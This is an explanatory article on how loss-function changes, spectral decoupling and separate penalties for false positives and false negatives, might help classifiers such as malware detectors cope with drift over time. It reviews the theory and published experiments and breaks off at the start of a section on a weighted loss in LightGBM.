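# Loss functions for distribution shift over time: spectral decoupling and separate penalties for false positives and false negatives

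## What changes after training, and what cross-entropy rewards

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as files into malware and harmless software, or news articles into topics. It learns from labelled examples collected in the past, then runs on data that arrive later. Later data usually differ from earlier data, and the gap tends to widen over time. This change in the data a deployed model receives is called drift. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), which presents a benchmark built from data that span years, describes a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches. The model did very well in 2008 but predicted double the true incidence in 2013.

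The usual remedy for drift is to retrain on newer examples, which someone first has to label. It takes less work to change the loss function, the formula that scores each prediction and whose value training tries to lower. Two modifications of the standard loss, cross-entropy, have attracted interest as defences against drift: spectral decoupling, which penalises large raw outputs, and separate penalties for missed positives and false alarms. Whether either can help depends on how cross-entropy treats the old data and how the data change after training.

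### From a file to a verdict

Maillet and Marais (2023), in *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift*, built a detector that reads 2,381 numbers, or features, from each file without running it: statistics of its bytes, header fields, the functions it imports. A toy detector with three yes-or-no features works on the same principle. Suppose training has produced these weights:

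- +2 if the file is packed, meaning compressed in a way that hides its code
- +3.6 if it writes into the memory of other programs
- −4.4 if it carries a publisher's valid digital signature
- a constant of −1.6 for every file

The sum for a given file is its logit, z. A packed file that writes into other programs' memory and has no signature has a logit of 2 + 3.6 − 1.6 = 4. The formula p = 1/(1+e^(-z)) turns the logit into a probability that the file is malware, here 0.98. A neural network's logit comes from a far more complicated calculation, but the same formula turns it into a probability.

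To act on the probability, the operator needs a decision threshold, usually 0.5 (a logit of zero). The detector flags every file whose probability is above it. A flagged file is a true positive if it is malicious and a false positive if it is harmless. A file that isn't flagged is a false negative if it is malicious and a true negative if it is harmless. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of malicious files that the detector misses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless files that it flags.

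The operator can move the threshold to trade a lower FNR for a higher FPR, or the reverse, without retraining. In the toy detector, an unsigned file with neither of the other two features has a logit of −1.6 and a probability of 0.17. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 makes the detector flag every such file, whether it is malware or harmless. Maillet and Marais note that an antivirus company usually prioritises a low FNR, whereas a security operations centre, where analysts must look at each alert, may care more about a low FPR.

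Even a low false positive rate can make a detector impractical when malware is rare. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. If there is one attack per hundred harmless events, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it finds.

### The loss and its gradient

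Binary cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. With y = 1 for malware and y = 0 for a harmless file, the loss on one example is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

Only one of the two terms is ever active. For a malicious file the loss is −log p, and the toy detector's scores on three malicious files look like this:

| Malicious file | Logit z | Probability p | Loss | Gradient p − y |
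|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packed, writes into other programs' memory | 4.0 | 0.982 | 0.018 | −0.018 |
| Packed only | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.513 | −0.401 |
| Packed, with a stolen signature | −4.0 | 0.018 | 4.018 | −0.982 |

The detector classifies the first two files correctly at a threshold of 0.5, one with high confidence and one with low confidence. It misclassifies the third with high confidence, and the loss on that file is over 200 times the loss on the file it confidently got right.

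The last column holds the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the logit rises. For cross-entropy, it is p − y. Multiplying this by a feature's value x gives the gradient for that feature's weight, (p − y)·x, as lecture slides from the University of Illinois derive. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a small step against the sum of these terms. The hesitant file therefore has about 22 times as much effect on the weights as the confident one. As the detector improves on an example, that example's effect shrinks but never reaches zero, because p can get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it.

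Doubling every weight in the toy detector, including the constant, doubles every logit. No file crosses the threshold, so no decision changes, but the loss on the first file falls from 0.018 to 0.0003 and the loss on the second falls from 0.513 to 0.371. Only the third file limits the size of the weights, because its loss rises from 4 to 8. Without that file in the training data, scaling up the weights would always lower the loss.

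Data are linearly separable when some set of weights puts every training example on the correct side of the boundary. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that on such data the gradient is never zero at finite weights, so gradient descent drives the logits towards infinity. The logits grow slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meanwhile, the direction of the weights, meaning their sizes relative to one another, settles on the boundary with the widest margin to the nearest examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes late training as mostly growth in scale, with a slow rotation towards that boundary.

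The proof is for linear models, but Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a neural network that they trained to classify small photographs. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass over the data, the size of the weights in its last layer grew from 13.6 to 27.5 and its training error fell from 4% to zero. On photographs held back from training, the average loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, even though the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The loss rose because the network gave higher probabilities to its remaining wrong answers, which cross-entropy penalizes more heavily.

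Large logits are not harmful in themselves, at least on data from the same source. Scaling them all up changes neither the detector's verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 nor its ranking of files by suspicion. Spectral decoupling adds (λ/2)z² to the loss, which stops the logits from growing. If it also lowers the FNR or the FPR, it must do so by changing the relative weights of the features, not just by making the logits smaller.

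### Three kinds of drift

A data set has a distribution of inputs, p(x), a share for each class, p(y), and a relation between the two, p(y|x), which is the probability of a label given the input. Any of them can change. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, give a malware example of each:

- **The inputs change** (covariate shift). Programs start to use some operating-system functions more often and others less.
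- **The class shares change** (label shift or prior probability shift). Malware becomes more common among the files that arrive.
- **The relation changes** (concept shift). A new malware family appears that, in the features the detector reads, looks just like harmless software.

These call for different responses. Take the class shares first. Suppose malware makes up a tenth of all files, and 40% of the files that are packed and nothing else are malicious. If malware then falls to one file in a hundred, while each class otherwise looks as it did before, that 40% drops to under 6%. Bayes' theorem gives the correction, which *Shift Happens* (2021) describes as an adjustment to the predicted probabilities. In this example it amounts to subtracting 2.4 from every logit, and that has the same effect on the verdicts as raising the threshold. Anyone who knows the new shares can do it without touching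 the loss. (The example also shows that the categories overlap. As *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out, a change in class shares can alter p(y|x) as well.)

The hardest case is a change in the relation between inputs and labels, because the old labels are now wrong for some inputs. A model trained on them with a different loss would learn the same outdated answers. A new loss has the best chance of helping when only the inputs change. The old labels are then still correct, and a model that had learned the true relation for every input would still be right. Real models learn it only approximately, and mainly for the kinds of input that were common in training.

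Researchers disagree about which kind of shift dominates in malware. Maillet and Marais hold that the sources of malware drift affect only the inputs. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, hold that updates to harmless software change the inputs, but that the main driver of drift is malware whose evolving behaviour changes the relation between features and labels. They measured both kinds of shift on two sets of Android apps and found that both grew over the first year of testing. Their measure of the changed relation compares the internal features that a trained network computes for old and new apps. As they describe it, this comparison uses no labels, so a change in the inputs alone could also increase it. Barbero and colleagues think it can be extremely difficult in practice to say how much error each kind causes, which seems the safer position.

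Researchers define "concept drift" in different ways. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, a review of over 130 publications, use it for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, but note that others treat it as just one type of "dataset shift". More recently, *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses the broad definition, while *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) formally counts only a change in p(y|x). Security researchers mostly use the term broadly, though Tran, Said and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification*, reserve it for a changing definition of malware. Maillet and Marais define drift by its effect, as the point after which a model's error exceeds a fixed limit. Using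 plain "drift" for any change in the incoming data over time avoids most of the confusion.

### Splitting by date

Researchers normally estimate a classifier's accuracy by testing it on randomly held-out examples. When data change over time, this hides the effect of the change. A random split of files from 2014 to 2018 puts files from every year in both the training and test sets, so the detector has already trained on 2018 malware when it is tested on 2018 malware. Malware also comes in families of closely related variants, and a random split will probably put at least one member of each family in the training set. In real use, new families appear that were not in the training set.

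A chronological split trains on older examples and tests on newer ones. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) strictly requires every training example to predate every test example. For one well-known Android detector, they measured an F1 score (which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct) of 0.85 with random splits and 0.47 with a chronological one. They also require the malware and the harmless files to come from the same period. Otherwise a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones, for instance by the system functions that existed when programmers wrote them. Yao and colleagues likewise cut each data set at a single date, and they report both the average result over later periods and the worst one.

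The usual baseline in such tests is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss over all the training data. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, object that ERM pools examples from every date as if they came from one unchanging source. A feature that predicted malware very well for six months and then stopped working can look as good, on average, as one that predicted it moderately well throughout.

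Zheng and colleagues also offer evidence that the old data contain features that stay useful over time. They call a feature stable if the share of apps that have it stays roughly constant over time, and discriminative if that share differs clearly between malware and harmless apps. They trained a neural detector on Android apps from 2014 and followed it through 30 later intervals up to 2021. The ten features that best separated the classes in 2014 continued to separate them, while the detector's performance kept falling. The detector often relied on other features, whose usefulness fluctuated. A different training method might do better, since the durable features were there to learn, but this doesn't show that a new loss would find them. The method that Zheng and colleagues propose also uses the date of each app, which neither spectral decoupling nor separate class penalties do.

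A loss fixed at training time can only change how a model uses the old data. A weight moves in proportion to the value of its feature, so if a feature is zero in every training file because the technique behind it did not exist yet, its weight gets no gradient from cross-entropy. Adding a penalty on the logit, or multiplying the loss on one class by five, changes the factor that multiplies the feature's value, but the gradient is still zero.

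### What a fair comparison needs

A report that a detector with a new loss catches more malware from later years should at least compare it with a detector trained with ordinary cross-entropy and tuned with equal care. The practical alternatives are moving the threshold and retraining on newer files, and a new loss that cannot beat moving the threshold is hardly worth the trouble.

Extra weight on missed malware pushes logits up for malware and harmless files alike, so the detector tends to catch more malware but also flag more harmless files, much as it would with a lower threshold. A lower FNR is therefore an improvement only if the FPR has not risen, or if the operator would accept the extra false alarms.

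Researchers should choose their settings (λ, the penalty factors, the threshold and when to stop training) using a validation set, a portion of the older data kept out of training for this purpose. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that 73% at least partly used information that would not have been available in practice, from the test set or from the future. Splitting by date does not prevent this on its own. If a researcher tries five values of λ on the newer files and reports the best result, the choice of λ relies on information that a company deploying the detector on the last day of the training period would not have had.

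## The 2021 study that introduced spectral decoupling

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) proposed spectral decoupling in *Gradient Starvation* to address a weakness of cross-entropy. Once a network has learned one feature that classifies most training examples correctly, the loss and gradient on those examples are close to zero, so the network learns little else from them. They call this gradient starvation. They were concerned with networks that rely on superficial cues, and none of their tests involved change over time. Gradient starvation matters for drift because a detector that has learned only one of several useful features has no others to use when that feature stops working.

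### How one feature starves another

Suppose a linear detector reads two features. The strong one is 3 in malware and −3 in harmless files, and the weak one is 1 and −1, so either would classify every training file correctly. Both weights start at zero and change in proportion to their feature's value, so the strong feature's weight is always three times the weak one's. When the logit of a malicious file reaches 4, the strong feature contributes 3.6 and the weak feature 0.4. By then the gradient has shrunk to 0.018 and training has nearly stopped. Without the strong feature, the weak one's weight would have had to grow ten times as large to produce the same logit.

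If malware authors later reverse the strong feature, the logit drops to −3.2 and the detector misses the file, even though the weak feature still indicates malware.

Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two versions of a two-dimensional dataset whose two classes form a pair of crescents. In one version, no straight line separates the crescents, and the network learned a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. For the other, they shifted the points slightly, which opened a narrow gap between the classes. The network then separated the classes using only the horizontal coordinate. Its loss was close to zero, but the boundary ran very close to the training points.

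Spectral decoupling brought the curve back. Longer training did not, and neither did a different optimiser, a different architecture, or the usual safeguards against overfitting, including weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights) and dropout (switching off random units during training).

### From weight decay to a penalty on the logits

The theory behind the penalty describes a simplified network. When a network is extremely wide, its weights hardly move during training, and its logits are close to a linear function of those small movements. Theorists call this the neural tangent kernel regime. If θ stands for the changes in the weights and z for the list of logits on the training examples, then

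z = Φθ.

Row i of the matrix Φ lists how fast the logit of example i changes with each weight, and Φ stays fixed throughout training. For a linear detector, Φ is the table of feature values, with one row per file.

If the labels are y = +1 and y = −1, the product yz, called the margin, is positive when the classification is correct. The same cross-entropy loss on one example can then be written as log(1 + e^(−yz)).

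**Step 1: define the features.** Let Y be the matrix with the labels on its diagonal. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, splits YΦ into three matrices:

YΦ = USVᵀ.

In this theory, the features are the columns of V, which are perpendicular directions in the space of weights. The diagonal matrix S holds the strength of each feature, s₁, s₂ and so on, and U holds the amount of each feature in each example. The network's response to the features is r = UᵀYz = SVᵀθ. Each feature is a combination of inputs and need not match anything a malware analyst would name.

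**Step 2: give each example its own variable.** Ordinary training with weight decay of strength λ minimises

Σ log(1 + e^(−yz)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

Every weight affects every example, which makes this hard to analyse directly. Pezeshki and colleagues therefore use an identity that holds for any margin m:

log(1 + e^(−m)) = the maximum over α of [H(α) − αm], with α between 0 and 1,

where H(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α). The maximum lies at α = 1/(1 + e^m), which is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. It is also the size of the gradient p − y, so α measures how much an example still has to teach. The best weights are a sum over the training examples, each multiplied by its label and its α, and divided by λ.

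**Step 3: follow the errors.** Substituting those weights leaves a problem in the α's alone. Gradient ascent on it, with learning rate η, follows the equation

dα/dt = η[log((1 − α)/α) − (1/λ) α US²Uᵀ].

The matrix US²Uᵀ couples the examples. Its entry for two examples measures how similar their features are in the network, with a minus sign if their labels differ. Learning one example lowers the error on all the examples that resemble it. The strengths are squared, so strong features dominate this similarity.

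Formally, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens with two features of unequal strength when each example contains mostly one feature and a little of the other. The effect is proportional to that small amount, and it disappears if the features are equally strong or if each occurs in a single example.

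**Step 4: move the penalty.** Spectral decoupling replaces the penalty on the weights with one on the logits:

Σ log(1 + e^(−yz)) + (λ/2)‖z‖².

Since Yz = USVᵀθ and U only rotates, ‖z‖² equals ‖SVᵀθ‖². Weight decay makes movement in every direction equally expensive. The new penalty makes movement along a feature more expensive the stronger the feature is. Repeating steps 2 and 3 puts an S⁻² beside the S², and the two cancel:

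US²S⁻²Uᵀ = UUᵀ = I,

dα/dt = η[log((1 − α)/α) − α/λ].

With the penalty, each example's error evolves independently of the others. The singular values in S are the spectrum of the matrix, and the method is called spectral decoupling because the penalty removes them from the equation, which also removes the coupling between examples.

The paper includes a small experiment with two training examples. One contains 0.8 of the first feature and −0.6 of the second, and the other contains 0.6 and 0.8. The second feature has strength 2, and the strength of the first rises from 2 to 6. For chosen penalty strengths, solving the equations gives these responses:

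| Penalty | Strength of first feature | Response to first | Response to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, λ = 1 | 2 | 1.46 | 0.21 |
| Weight decay, λ = 1 | 6 | 3.62 | 0.16 |
| Spectral decoupling, λ = 0.1 | 2 | 2.29 | 0.33 |
| Spectral decoupling, λ = 0.1 | 6 | 2.29 | 0.33 |

Under weight decay, the second feature loses a quarter of its response merely because the first became stronger. Under spectral decoupling, nothing changes.

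Pezeshki and colleagues also explain the effect without equations. Partway through training, a network can lower the loss on an example either by relying more on a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. Relying more on the old feature also inflates the logits of all other examples that contain it, which increases the penalty.

The cancellation requires UUᵀ to be the identity, which is true only if the network can set the logit of every training example independently. A very wide network usually can, but a linear detector with 300 weights and 1,000 training files cannot, so some coupling remains. In addition, a linear model can rebalance two features only if they vary separately in some of the training files. In the detector with values of 3 and 1, the two features always move together and form a single direction, so spectral decoupling would stop the logit's growth earlier but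 leave the weights at three to one.

### Where the logit stops

For a single malicious file, the loss with the penalty is −log p + (λ/2)z², and its gradient is p − 1 + λz. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the gradient is zero where

σ(−z) = λz.

Plain cross-entropy has no finite optimum, but any positive λ produces one:

| λ | Best logit | Probability of malware |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | approaches 1 |
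| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 2.13 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The decoupled equation converges to the same point for every training example, so in theory all examples end up equally far from the decision boundary, whichever features they contain.

The penalty also changes how each example affects training. With λ = 0.1, the gradients on the toy detector's three malicious files (logits 4, 0.4 and −4) change from −0.018, −0.401 and −0.982 to +0.382, −0.361 and −1.382. For the file with logit 4, which the detector already classified correctly and confidently, training now lowers the logit by reducing the weights of the features that raised it.

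An operator who adopts the penalty has to choose a new decision threshold. With λ = 0.1, a harmless file that the detector has learned perfectly still gets a 0.16 probability of being malicious. A threshold of 0.15, which might suit a detector trained with plain cross-entropy, would flag that file.

### Coloured digits, hair colour and disturbed photographs

The clearest demonstration in the paper uses Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that relies on shape alone can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. A classifier that relies on colour therefore does well on the training data and far worse than chance on the test data.

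| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (ERM) | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Risk extrapolation | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Cross-entropy on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation are both designed to find relations that hold across several training environments, so they require labels showing which part of the data each image came from. Spectral decoupling did about as well on the pooled data without these labels.

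Spectral decoupling did so without discarding colour. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the colour, the networks trained with cross-entropy and with spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the misleading cue. The network trained with invariant risk minimisation scored 49.6%, as one would expect from a model that ignores colour. But the network trained with spectral decoupling was less confident in the colour and had also learned the shapes, so its predictions usually followed shape when both cues were present. This is encouraging for malware detection, where nobody knows in advance which features will become less predictive, but the model still uses those features and makes some errors because of them.

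The second test uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with 162,000 training images. The task is to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images, so a network can do well on average by treating maleness as evidence of dark hair. With cross-entropy, average accuracy was 94.6%, but accuracy on blond men, the worst group, was 40.4%. With spectral decoupling, average accuracy was 91.6% and worst-group accuracy was 83.2%. Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group and requires gender labels during training, reached 91.8% and 87.8%.

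This was not the plain penalty, however. For CelebA, Pezeshki and colleagues used (λ/2)(z − γ)², which pulls the logit towards a target γ instead of zero, and they tuned λ and γ separately for each class. The best values were λ = 0.012 and γ = 2.5 for blond hair, and λ = 0.088 and γ = 0.44 for dark. With these four settings, the loss on a single blond example is lowest at a logit of about 4.0, and the loss on a dark-haired one at about −1.55. The variant thus favours "blond", the rarer class, much as a lower threshold for "blond" would. Since the worst group consists of blond people whom the network had called dark-haired, some of the 43-point gain may come from this tilt. A comparison with a moved threshold, or with class weights on ordinary cross-entropy, would have settled how much. (Later work has combined the penalty with class weights, and also applied it to medical images.)

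The third test used small photographs of animals and objects from the CIFAR collections, which an attack algorithm altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. On altered images from the ten-class set, accuracy rose from 30.1% to 67.7% with λ = 0.01. On the hundred-class set, it rose from 14.3% to 24.9% with λ = 0.05. Accuracy on unaltered images did not fall, and on the hundred-class set it rose slightly, from 69.2% to 70.5%. According to the paper, larger values of λ do reduce accuracy on unaltered images. The result is consistent with a decision boundary farther from the data, but alterations computed to fool one particular network are a poor substitute for the changes in software over several years.

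### How far the results carry

The proofs apply to wide, linearised networks, but the experiments use ordinary networks, in which Φ changes during training. The experiments are therefore evidence that the method can work where the proofs don't apply, but not that the theory explains why.

A bigger worry is that the tuning relied on knowledge of the shift. On Colored MNIST, Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings for every method with access to the test environment, as is customary for that benchmark. They call the result only a probe of what the penalty can do. Their search also led them to switch the penalty on only after 450 training steps. They point out that ordinary overfitting began at about that step, so one might find it without looking at the test data. That would determine when to start the penalty, but not how strong to make it. For the CIFAR tests, they chose λ by the average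 of clean and disturbed accuracy, which again assumes that the developer knows what kind of change is coming.

"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" also notes that starvation can be useful. If the same dominant feature is reliable in training and in use, ignoring the weaker ones protects the network against overfitting. A detector facing little drift could therefore lose accuracy if it relied on more features.

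Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, put spectral decoupling through an independent test. They compared seven methods with standard training, using the same network and the same search over settings for every method on a given data set. Their measure is accuracy averaged over groups, so that rare groups count as much as common ones:

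| Data set | Standard training | Spectral decoupling | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 80.3% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Biased MNIST | 42.0% | 41.3% | 56.6% |
| GQA (questions about pictures) | 44.8% | 46.9% | 45.1% |

The gain on CelebA held up, although that result comes from a single run. There was no gain on Biased MNIST, a data set that Shrestha and colleagues built with seven misleading cues at once, including the colour of the digit, its position and the shapes around it. Each cue agrees with the digit in 70% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Malware probably resembles Biased MNIST more than CelebA, since many features can lose their value over the same period. Shrestha and colleagues also tuned every method on validation data in which the groups counted equally, and found the methods highly sensitive to that choice.

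### A rival explanation: the widest margin

Gradient starvation is the claim that a network learns the quick feature first, which leaves no gradient for learning the others. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, instead attribute shortcut learning to the solution that training approaches, however long it runs. They define a shortcut as a feature whose relation to the label changes between settings, and a stable feature as one whose relation does not change.

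In the study's main example, the stable feature always equals the label, so a classifier could be perfect using that feature alone. A shortcut feature agrees with the label only 90% of the time, but its values are ten times as large. The other 298 features are noise. The researchers trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes, training accuracy was 100% and the training loss was around one billionth, but test accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing.

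The reason is that gradient descent on separable data converges to the boundary with the widest margin, as Soudry and colleagues showed. This boundary is given by the smallest weights that produce a margin of at least 1 on every training example. A margin of 1 requires a weight of 1 on the stable feature but only 0.1 on the shortcut, whose values are ten times as large, so the squared weight is a hundredth of the size. The shortcut is wrong for a tenth of the examples, but the model can memorise those from the noise features. Puli and colleagues prove that, with a strong enough shortcut and enough noise features, combining the shortcut with memorised noise requires smaller weights than any classifier that relies more on the stable feature.

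In the solution that uses the shortcut, examples that follow it tend to have larger margins than the exceptions. A classifier that uses only the stable feature gives them all the same margin. Puli and colleagues prove a converse for their example: if there are fewer features than training examples, a linear classifier with equal margins on all of them must use the stable feature alone. This led them to losses that fall as the margin m grows, up to a point, and then rise again. They call these margin-control losses and test four:

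- **σ-damp** replaces m in the cross-entropy formula with m(1 − σ(m/T)), which peaks when m is about 1.28T.
- **σ-stitch** is ordinary cross-entropy up to a chosen margin u. Beyond it, the loss uses 2u − m in place of m, so that it climbs back up.
- **marg-log** adds λ log(1 + z²) to cross-entropy.
- **Spectral decoupling** adds λz², here without the factor of a half.

Spectral decoupling reached 100% test accuracy on the linear example. Puli and colleagues argue that the 2021 theory cannot explain this result because its proof of starvation assumes that training examples are nearly at right angles to each other. In their data, any two examples that share a label and a shortcut value are strongly aligned. The model also has fewer weights than examples, so the cancellation in step 4 is incomplete.

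In both accounts, though, the penalty leads to the same margin on every example. This is where the decoupled equation settles, and it is the condition that Puli and colleagues want. They caution that when a model has more weights than examples, as most neural networks do, many solutions give equal margins, so equal margins alone do not guarantee that the model uses the stable feature.

They then compared the losses on CelebA and two other data sets. In Waterbirds, the task is to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and the background is misleading. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and mentions of particular demographic groups are misleading. The table gives accuracy on the worst group. The first number in each cell comes from settings chosen using group labels in the validation data, and the second from settings chosen without them.

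| Loss | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| marg-log | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

All four losses beat cross-entropy on all three data sets. Spectral decoupling has the highest figures of the four on Waterbirds and CivilComments, while marg-log and σ-stitch lead on CelebA. Each figure averages only two runs, so gaps of a point or two between the four mean little. As in the 2021 paper, the losses had separate settings for each class, because the classes are imbalanced in all three data sets.

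Ordinary cross-entropy scored 40.4% on the worst CelebA group in the 2021 paper and 72.8% in the experiments by Puli and colleagues, who tuned the learning rate and weight decay and used the group labels to decide when to stop training. The advantage of spectral decoupling over cross-entropy shrank from 43 points to under 9. The experiments differ in other details, so the comparison is rough, but a large part of the original gain probably came from a weak baseline.

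The new losses were much easier to tune than cross-entropy. Cross-entropy exceeded 60% accuracy on the worst CelebA group with only two of eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Every margin-control loss exceeded 70% with all eight, provided its own settings were well chosen.

The theorems assume a stable feature that predicts the label perfectly. This is reasonable for hair colour, which is visible in the picture, though Puli and colleagues found mislabelled images even there. Malware detection probably has no such feature. If the best stable feature is imperfect, a fading feature can add information about the old files, and the most accurate classifier for those files will then use it.

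### Later work and simpler remedies

Theorists have since found that features also compete outside the linear regime. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task in which the label depends on whether two inputs match, so neither input predicts the label alone. A shortcut added to the data competes with this relation and eventually suppresses it. When the shortcut's correlation with the label is at its maximum, the shortcut always comes to dominate.

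In language models, gradient starvation may delay learning more than prevent it. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, trained a small transformer on artificial computer code. The gradients for variable names stayed low while the model learned punctuation and keywords. They then surged, and accuracy rose with them. Zhao and Du's explanation is that a token that gets almost no attention from the model passes back almost no gradient. Their remedy is an additional training objective, not a penalty on the logits.

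Later papers use the term "gradient starvation" more loosely. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) applies it to common words crowding out rare ones. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning in which all attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, leaving no difference to learn from. Evidence of starvation in either of these senses does not support spectral decoupling.

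One simpler remedy is to raise the learning rate, so that the model trains in larger steps. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tried this on a range of data sets with misleading cues, including versions of Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds. Accuracy on test data without the misleading correlation, or on the worst group, generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. Large learning rates consistently did about as well as or better than changes to batch size, momentum or weight penalties, and than focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that puts more weight on hard examples. They did not test spectral decoupling, so it remains unclear whether it works better than a large learning rate.

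Explanations for this effect differ. Puli and colleagues, who saw it in their baseline, think that large steps and strong weight decay act like margin control by keeping the margins from growing. Barsbey and colleagues think that large steps make the logits grow quickly, so the network becomes confident in the shortcut early on. On their account, it is then confidently wrong about the exceptions, and cross-entropy penalizes those errors so heavily that they dominate the gradient. As evidence, they report that final accuracy correlated strongly with the largest share of the loss that the exceptions reached during training. Both explanations could be right about different stages of training.

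Spectral decoupling gives the exceptions a similar influence without large logits. Suppose that λ is 0.1 and a network relying only on the shortcut has reached logits of 1.63 in the shortcut's direction. The examples that follow the shortcut are at their optimum and contribute no gradient. Each exception contributes a gradient of 1, with 0.84 from cross-entropy and 0.16 from the penalty.

For linear models, an even simpler substitute is to whiten the data and then fit logistic regression with an ordinary penalty on squared weights, which standard software can do. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) studies linear classifiers that run on the internal outputs of a trained network. Whitening rotates and rescales these outputs until every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. Without whitening,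 the penalty favours directions in which the data vary a lot, because a small weight there has a large effect on the logit. Whitening removes that advantage. On centred data, the sum of the squared logits is proportional to the sum of the squared weights after whitening, so this method is equivalent to spectral decoupling.

The equivalence also reveals a drawback, because whitening enlarges directions in which the training data barely vary, and some of those contain only noise. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, Holstege and colleagues got nearly perfect accuracy on shifted data as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. They recommend a corrected estimate of the variances when there are many features relative to examples, because the usual estimate becomes unreliable. A malware data set with thousands of features, many of them rare, could have the same problem.

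With all of these remedies, it is still difficult to choose the strength from old data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a shortcut can improve accuracy on data from the same source as the training set. In Colored MNIST, an extreme case, colour alone gives the right label for 80% to 90% of the training images, while the network with spectral decoupling got 70% of them right. A developer who picked λ by accuracy on held-out images from the same source would have picked zero.

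When a near-perfect stable feature exists, ordinary validation data can be enough to choose the settings for spectral decoupling. Puli and colleagues used no group labels and chose the settings by accuracy averaged over the classes, and they gained 7 to 13 points on the worst group. With drifting data, a developer can validate on the last months before the cut-off date, but a positive λ will score better there only if the features that will fail later have already begun to weaken.

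## A malware detector with separate penalties for misses and false alarms

In its plain form, spectral decoupling treats malware and harmless files alike. The other modification of cross-entropy gives each class its own weight. In *Malware Detection Using LightGBM With a Custom Logistic Loss Function*, Gao, Hasegawa and colleagues (2022) multiplied the loss on malicious files by one factor and the loss on harmless files by another. They wanted fewer false alarms, because analysts who receive many of them lose trust in the detector and may get to real incidents too late. They were not studying drift. Gao's doctoral thesis, *Effective Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Malware Detection and Classification* (2023), describes the experiments in detail.

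### The weighted loss in a boosted-tree program

With a factor α for malware and β for harmless files, the loss on one file is

L = −[α y log p + β (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

α is the penalty on missed malware (P_FN), and β is the penalty on false alarms (P_FP). Setting both to 1 gives ordinary cross-entropy.

Gao's detector uses decision trees rather than a neural network. LightGBM, a Microsoft program, builds hundreds of these trees, one after another. Each tree applies a series of tests to a file's features, and the results lead to a leaf with a value. The file's logit is the sum of its leaf values across all the trees.

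To build the next tree, LightGBM needs the gradient of the loss for each file and the rate at which that gradient changes as the logit rises (the second derivative of the loss).

| File | Gradient | Second derivative |
|---|---|---|
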